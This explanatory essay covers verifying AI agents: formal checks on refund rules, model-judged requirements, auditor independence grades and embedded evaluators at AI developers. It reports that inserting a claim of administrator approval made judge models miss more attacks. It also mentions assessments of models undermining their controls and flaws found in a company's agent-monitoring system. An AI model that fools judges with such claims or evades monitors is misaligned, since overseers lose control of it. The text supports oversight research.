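Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The 33 requirements that code could not enforce included rules about tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense.

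The 74% figure probably overstates how much of a typical agent's work a program can check. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no requirements and 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The airline and car rules came from the few benchmarks with precise requirements, and language models wrote the medical rules. The figure also counts every requirement equally, regardless of how much harm each one prevents.

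A company can move a requirement into the first group by rewriting it, but the new version may require something different. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program could enforce a narrower version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". The company could prove that its agent follows this rule, even though the agent couldn't compensate a customer who wrote "I want my money back". The shop could similarly restrict its agent to fixed email templates, which would prevent the misleading sentence but also stop the agent from answering unusual questions.

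If the company keeps the original wording, a second model has to judge each case, and its errors limit any guarantee. Ray had 23 models score 132 instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. When the target for missed attacks was 10%, one of the better models wrongly blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. Adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 models. Numerical limits on refunds avoid this weakness because the check never reads such claims.

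### Can a language model draw the boundary?

A company with thousands of obligations might ask a language model to sort them by whether they are "decidable". Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can do this, counting a requirement as decidable if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts without interpretation. An auditor's verdict of "undecidable" means instead that records are missing.

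Four models from three developers sorted 832 conditions from six sources, including the AI Act, guidance from FINRA and the rules of a working credit agent. They repeated the task under different instructions and wordings, producing about 22,000 labels in all. Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. The four models were not unanimous on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act.

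None of the four models reliably recognised conditions that require judgement. GPT-4o wrongly classified 1% of these conditions as decidable in regulatory text, but 71% in the credit agent's rules. All four models made this mistake more often on the agent's rules. The mistake is also more dangerous there, because a program then decides something that needed judgement and nobody reviews the result.

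One such rule forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Because the agent writes that field itself, a check that reads it would only confirm the agent's own account. Rhodes therefore proposes accepting a condition as decidable only if a program written to check it passes several tests, including that it reads only fields the agent can't write. On the credit agent's rules, this procedure accepted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, while requiring all four models to agree accepted 41, seven of them wrongly. The new procedure was barely more precise, at 85% against 83%, and found half as many of the decidable conditions.

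The main models are now old, and the credit agent supplied only 73 conditions, so the exact error rates may not apply to current systems. Another language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text. But the low agreement doesn't depend on those answers, and it also appeared on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. A company should therefore have people review the boundary, particularly for rules that a model classifies as decidable.

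### When a formula is valid but wrong

Even a decidable requirement can be mistranslated into a formal language. *Beyond Type-checking* points out that a well-formed formula "can still express the wrong relation". On the planning benchmark described earlier, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed, although most translations on that benchmark had the wrong meaning.

That result comes from the survey by Dantas and colleagues, who searched six databases in May 2026 under PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. They screened 71 records, read 47 in full and included 38. They rated the certainty of nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine. None reached "High", two were "Moderate" and seven were "Very Low", a rating that means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

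Each of the seven lost a level for the same three reasons: weaknesses in how the studies were done, test settings unlike real use, and too few studies or tasks for a precise estimate. For example, the study behind the "verifier tax" reported no confidence intervals. One of the two claims rated "Moderate" is that models translate requirements into well-formed logical formulas more than 90% of the time. The claim that they often get the meaning wrong in planning tasks is rated "Very Low". The evidence about the form of specifications is therefore better than the evidence about their meaning, which matters more for safety.

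The survey has its own weaknesses. One person did the original screening. When three of the researchers later screened a repeated search, they agreed well with one another, but they found 11 relevant studies that the survey had missed, and all three considered three of the included studies outside its scope. Dantas and colleagues also started every claim's rating at "High", although GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "Low". Starting at "Low" would only lower the ratings.

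*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested whether two models would formalise the same text in the same way. It used the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or body mass index. One model turned the numerical criteria into a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The other model read the same text and wrote a program to decide whether a patient qualifies. This second model saw the names and types of the specification's variables, but not the limits the specification set. Dafny then checked whether the program always gave the answer that the specification required.

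| Specification by | Program by | Verified | Models contradicted each other | One model missed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

The percentages leave out documents where a model produced no usable output. Some disagreements were small but consequential, such as "over 18" versus "18 or over". In one trial, one model's output required patients to be at least 18 and the other's required them to be under 18.

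Some of the proofs succeeded for trivial reasons:

- In an earlier design, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 programs at the first attempt, because the models had almost nothing left to disagree about.
- One program simply called the specification and returned its answer. It matched perfectly without containing any independent reading of the criteria.
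- One specification that passed was impossible for any patient to satisfy. A program that rejected everybody would have met it.

The design somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the model writing the specification was told to read literally, the other was told to infer the trial's intent, and neither could correct its work after a failed check. Maji also had no reference answers, so the verified share measures agreement rather than accuracy. The trivial successes don't depend on those choices, and they show why an assessor has to read the specification and the program as well as the verifier's result.

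### What partial guarantees are worth

Defenders of formal assurance can point out that even the flawed refund rules limited the damage. The customer received £300 without approval but could not have received more. A guarantee that covers only part of an agent's behaviour can still prevent a class of failures.

Hong and colleagues tested their three agents with and without checks in code. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of task runs, although their instructions contained the rules. The checks made such violations impossible by construction. Task completion stayed level or improved, rising from 59% to 72% for the car assistant, perhaps because the agents could read why a call had failed and try again. With LeanGuard, completion fell on the shop tasks, so the effect of checks on completion evidently depends on the rules and the tasks.

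Companies can also test their specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the result be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's tool has one model translate the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the two texts. On a set of textbook Dafny programs, it flagged 94.5% of the 182 mismatched examples, all of which Dafny had verified, and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct specifications.

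This kind of test would not have caught the mistake in Rule B. The formula translates back into English as "any single refund above £200 needs approval", which is exactly what the shop wrote. The shop needed somebody to ask how much a customer could get without approval. A model checker could have calculated the amount, £300, and the shop would have seen at once that this was more than it intended.

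Every other method also depends on stated requirements. A tester needs to know which refunds count as failures. A clerk who approves refunds never sees the two payments of £150, because the policy doesn't send them for approval. An auditor who applied the written policy would find both compliant. Unlike a proof checker, though, a tester or auditor may notice that the split looks suspicious and question the rule. A company loses that safeguard if it treats the proof as a reason to stop testing and auditing.

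### What a certificate should say

A certificate that calls the agent "formally verified" would mislead most readers, who would reasonably assume that it covers the emails. Ray recommends that reports on runtime checks state the policy language, the outside facts and data they trust, the error rates of any model acting as judge, and whether the agent can see that a call was blocked. A certificate for the refund agent could follow the same principle:

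| Part | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Property | For each order, this check never allows total refunds above the price paid. It never allows a refund that leaves the total above £200 without a person's grant for that refund. |
| Program | The proof covers version 4 of the refund check, identified by the attached hash. It doesn't cover the language model. |
| Assumptions | Every refund passes through the check, which handles requests one at a time. Stored prices, totals and grants are correct. |
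| Not covered | Whether a refund is deserved, what the agent writes to customers, and refunds spread over several orders. |
| Specification | The names of the people who wrote, approved and tried to defeat it, with the cases they tested. |
| Expiry | The certificate lapses if the rules, the check or the route to the payment company changes. |

The shop's managers should state the requirements in plain language, because they know what they want approval to prevent. *Intent Formalization* likewise holds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. An engineer can then write the formula, with a language model's help, and show the managers examples of what it allows and blocks. Someone who didn't help write the formula, preferably with experience of refund fraud, should check it for loopholes. Where an agent could harm people outside the company, a regulator should set the minimum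 requirements, because the company may not suffer the harm caused by leaving one out.

Having two people formalise the requirements separately would also help. In Maji's study, disagreements between the models often revealed a decision that somebody had to make, such as whether an 18-year-old qualifies. The shop could likewise use disagreements between the two people to find unclear wording before an attacker does.

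### Evidence that proof reduces harm

The studies of LeanGuard and of the three agents that Hong and colleagues tested compare agents with and without checks. They provide good evidence that enforcing rules outside the model prevents violations, but they don't show how much a machine-checked proof adds, because a well-tested check without a proof might block nearly all the same calls. To find out, researchers would have to compare a proved check with an ordinary one that enforces the same policy on the same agent.

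They would also need to count harms instead of blocked calls, because blocking a call changes what an agent does next. In 389 paired runs, a strict check that Ray tested stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. A trial with the refund agent could randomly assign customers to one of the two checks, then have people who don't know which check was used count wrongful refunds, wrongful refusals and misleading emails.

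Such a trial would have to be large. If one refund in 1,000 goes wrong with the ordinary check and the proof halves that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rarer and more serious harms, it would be more practical to investigate whether each incident happened because the check broke its specification, an assumption failed, or the agent did something harmful that the specification allowed. A proof could have prevented only the first kind. If most incidents involved harmful actions that the specification allowed, companies should spend more on writing and testing specifications than on proving that checks meet them.

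## Who should do the checking

Whoever investigates why an agent caused harm must be able to identify the cause and be willing to report it. If a shop's agent issues a wrongful refund, the shop's own engineers could examine it within hours, but they may have written the rule that allowed it and so have a reason to hide the mistake. An outside auditor doesn't have that reason, but knows the system less well and may hope to work for the shop again next year.

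### Four kinds of checker

The provider of the payments agent could assess it in-house or pay an auditor to do so. An insurer, a regulator or a large customer could appoint the auditor instead, or a public authority could have its own staff assess the agent.

| | Self-assessment | Auditor the company pays | Auditor somebody else appoints | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Staff know the agent and its history | Has seen other companies' agents | The same specialists are available | Can compare the whole industry, but struggles to hire |
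| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law or the appointing body can secure | Can demand records where the law allows |
| Cost | Lowest | A fee | A fee, plus the cost of running the scheme | Falls on taxpayers or an industry levy |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Slower, because the appointment comes first | Slowest for routine work |
| Conflict of interest | The company judges its own work | A bad report may lose the client | The appointing body has interests of its own | No fee to lose, but possible political pressure |

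Self-assessment works best for agents that change often, because a provider can repeat its tests the same day it alters a tool, with staff who know why the old version behaved as it did. EU law relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems. However, a company has good reason to look for faults that cost it money, but less reason to look for harm to others, such as job applicants its agent unfairly rejects.

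A company can hire an auditor with the right skills without waiting for a regulator, and may share more information with a firm that has signed a confidentiality agreement. Under ISO/IEC 42001, companies usually hire their own certifiers. The weakness of this arrangement is that an auditor who fails a client may lose several years of fees.

A specialist appointed by an insurer or regulator can do the same work without needing the audited company's goodwill. But an insurer cares mainly about harm that leads to claims, so it might appoint somebody who is good at finding false payments but gives little attention to discrimination. A public authority can look for both. It can also compel a company to cooperate and can combine confidential findings from competitors, which no private auditor could easily do.

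### Three grades of independence

Professional codes treat an auditor's independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, which first appeared in September 2026, proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

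| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different developer's model and different tools | Signed records, with outside copies that reveal later changes |
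| 3 | Somebody else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate source of data | Records from protected hardware, which also guards against invented entries |

The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade, because a single weakness can produce an undeserved good report. An auditor under the company's control can approve anything the company wants, one with the agent's blind spots misses what the agent misses, and altered records can support a false account. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor for the payments agent, which earns the audit a 3 for control. If the auditor relies on an AI reviewer with the same model and set-up as the agent, and on the agent's own account of its payments, the other two grades are 0, so the overall grade is also 0.

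The scale has some odd results. It gives a notified body the top grade for control, although Article 43 of the AI Act generally lets a provider choose which notified body to use. Read literally, it also gives an unsigned log no more than 1 for evidence, even if the log comes from a payment company whose records the shop can't alter. Under the paper's method, auditors should state separately what each important record covers, because even a high evidence grade doesn't establish that the records are complete.

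### Why more auditors may not help

The second axis matters because AI reviewers now do part of the auditing, and reviewers that share the payments agent's model may all accept the same forged invoice.

The paper describes this with a formula from reliability engineering, where redundant safety equipment can fail all at once for a common reason. Let s be the chance that something the reviewers share makes all of them miss a fault, and q the chance that each one otherwise misses it independently. For k reviewers:

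chance that all of them miss the fault = s + (1 − s) × qᵏ

With s = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the results are:

| Reviewers on the same model | Chance that all miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 27.2% |
| 3 | 22.2% |
| 5 | 20.2% |
| 10 | 20.0% |

Adding reviewers that share a model reduces only their independent mistakes, so at least 20% of faults get past all of them, however many there are. Two reviewers that each miss 44% of faults but fail independently of one another would both miss only 19.4% (0.44 × 0.44), which is slightly below that minimum.

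Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. But nobody has measured s for audits of agents. Figures on how often pairs of reviewers fail together can't show how high the minimum is, or whether there is one, so tests would need at least three reviewers.

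For many checks, an auditor can avoid the problem by not using a language model. An ordinary program can add up the refunds on each order, and a person can phone a supplier. Neither uses the agent's model, but both can apply the same wrong rule as the agent, such as the shop's original Rule B.

The paper estimates that a conventional internal audit finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is calculated rather than observed. It assumes that a company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family as a reviewer and reads the provider's logs. The paper also assumes that 90% of the reviewer's misses have a shared cause, so the reviewer catches 9.9% of what the first agent missed. The team is assumed to report 60% of those catches, which gives 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the calculation leaves out any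 faults that the human auditors find for themselves.

The same model suggests that a company should switch the reviewer to a different AI model before it switches from an internal auditor to an outside one. For the kind of fault each handles worst, an internal team with a different AI model and well-protected records reports 51.6% of faults, while an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports 8.9%. These figures also depend on assumed values. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% on this measure, which shows a limitation of the lowest-grade rule, so a buyer should ask for all three grades.

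### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews. Most of its income comes from donations. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a lot of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so the organization can afford to turn work down.

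In its reviews, METR assesses whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion and, separately, whether METR agrees with that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model.

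Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section assessing the danger that its models might act against people's wishes where the stakes are high. The report also includes a review of that assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. If Claude were the only reviewer, the review would score 0 for shared components. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have concluded from that version.

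Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review and did neither. Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October, a company may redact confidential information, but METR can disclose that it did so and whether any important finding depends on what was removed. This proved useful within weeks, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they have to trust METR's judgement on much of the assessment.

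The reviews also contain disagreements that a company would probably not have volunteered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators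 get less access and narrower publishing rights.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing this late could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Outside pressure can also improve a company's own checks. For example, Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

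OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

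Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research has also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A short delay can give a company time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. But without a fixed limit on delays, a company could keep selling a product while customers wait to learn about its faults.

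Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also concluded that the agreements fell short of the promise. Three weeks of restricted access were still enough for one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to find a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

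Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended.

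The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and the three-axis scale doesn't capture METR's position well. METR takes no fee, so it is more independent than an ordinary paid auditor, but it works by invitation and lacks the enforceable access required for a score of 3. Its published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that it isn't simply friendly, but doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened an important product.

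Deep access also creates a security risk, since an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed METR's systems in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

### What carries over to a company's own agent

These audits concern the most capable models and the companies that build them. The shop can learn from them whether a model's developer monitors it properly, but not whether the shop's own refund tool has a limit. Six people working for four months do two person-years of work, which costs £200,000 at £100,000 a year each. Spending that much makes no sense for an agent whose losses the shop has capped at £5,000.

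The shop needs a cheaper audit by somebody with different skills. An accountant with a short program can compare the agent's refunds with the payment company's records without access to the model's inner workings. The records are also easier to get, because the shop owns most of them and can authorise the payment company to release the rest. The shop can't examine the model itself, so it depends on what the developer and its evaluators publish about it. One good audit of a model can serve thousands of businesses, but each business has to arrange its own checks of tools, permissions and records.

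METR's disclosure rules apply almost unchanged to an employer's auditor. The auditor could state which records the employer withheld and whether the verdict depends on them, as METR does for redactions.

New York City has required deployers of automated hiring tools to get independent bias audits since 2023. But *Who Audits Whom* points out that the law's definition of independence covers only control of the auditor. An auditor could use the recruitment agent's own model to judge the agent's rankings and still count as independent. In the EU, certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to carry out their own assessments of the effects on fundamental rights from 2 December 2027 and send the results to a public authority.

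### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Just before these powers took effect, Stan reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. If every assessment needed a team of six, as METR's and Apollo Research's do, the unit could carry out only six at a time, even with all its staff assigned to them.

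The office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. METR has a small contract to advise it on assessing loss of control. This makes sense when few people have the skills, but it means a regulator and a company it regulates both rely on the same small organisation.

So far the Commission has used its powers mainly to ask questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urge the Commission to go further where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify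 them. Thirty-six people can check a few important claims thoroughly, but not everything that every developer reports.

These powers cover models, so they don't make the AI Office responsible for auditing the shop's refund agent. National authorities will do most of the supervision of high-risk agents such as the recruitment agent, and they will need their own specialists.

### Voluntary or compulsory

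Voluntary audits can start quickly and examine a company closely. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and METR's team had access by the middle of October. By contrast, the AI Office gained its powers more than five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. A company may also share more with an evaluator it trusts than with an official who can fine it. According to Curi, the White House would prefer that the industry find ways to police itself.

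*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a different reason for caution about compulsory audits. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Investigators should instead generate evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

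The argument for making audits compulsory is that a company can refuse a voluntary audit, narrow its scope or end it, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. OpenAI's agreements fell short of its promise, which shows how easily terms can shrink. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency was good but "only based on their goodwill".

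Cotra's objection applies much less to ordinary agents. "No payment above £5,000 went out without a grant" is a precise claim that an auditor can check today. Compulsory audits are therefore easiest to justify for agents that move large sums or affect people's jobs, where the criteria are clear and the people at risk can't negotiate an audit themselves. For the most capable models, a law could require access and publication now without prescribing the tests, which evaluators could keep improving.

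### Rules for appointment, payment, access and publication

A company that chooses, pays and informs its auditor, and can edit the report, has four ways to influence the result. Each needs its own rule:

| Weakness | Rule that would address it |
|---|---|
| The company picks a lenient auditor | A regulator or insurer assigns one from an approved list, and the company can object only to a conflict of interest |
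| The auditor fears losing the fee | The company pays a set amount into a common fund, and the auditor serves a fixed term |
| The auditor hopes for a job at the company | Auditors disclose their ties and wait a set period before joining a company they audited |
| The company hides records | The auditor has a legal right to see them, and the report lists every refusal |
| The company removes bad findings | No veto, redactions only for listed reasons, and a statement of whether the conclusions depend on them |
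| The company delays the report | A fixed limit, such as 90 days, with immediate warnings if people are in danger |
| The auditor's AI shares the agent's faults | The report names the models on both sides, and a person or an ordinary program repeats the most important checks |
| The authority has too few specialists | An industry levy pays for them, and they concentrate on the uses that could do most harm |

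Someone other than the company and the auditor should settle disputes about redactions, because both have reasons to exaggerate. The company may describe an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, and the auditor may underestimate how useful a technical detail would be to an attacker.

The full set of rules would be excessive for the refund agent. The shop could assess it internally and have an outsider compare the logs once a year. An appointed auditor is justified for a payments agent that could ruin a company. The authority could check whether auditors are too lenient by repeating a random sample of their work. If it re-examined 20 clean reports from one auditor and found serious faults in five, it would have good reason to reopen that auditor's other reports.
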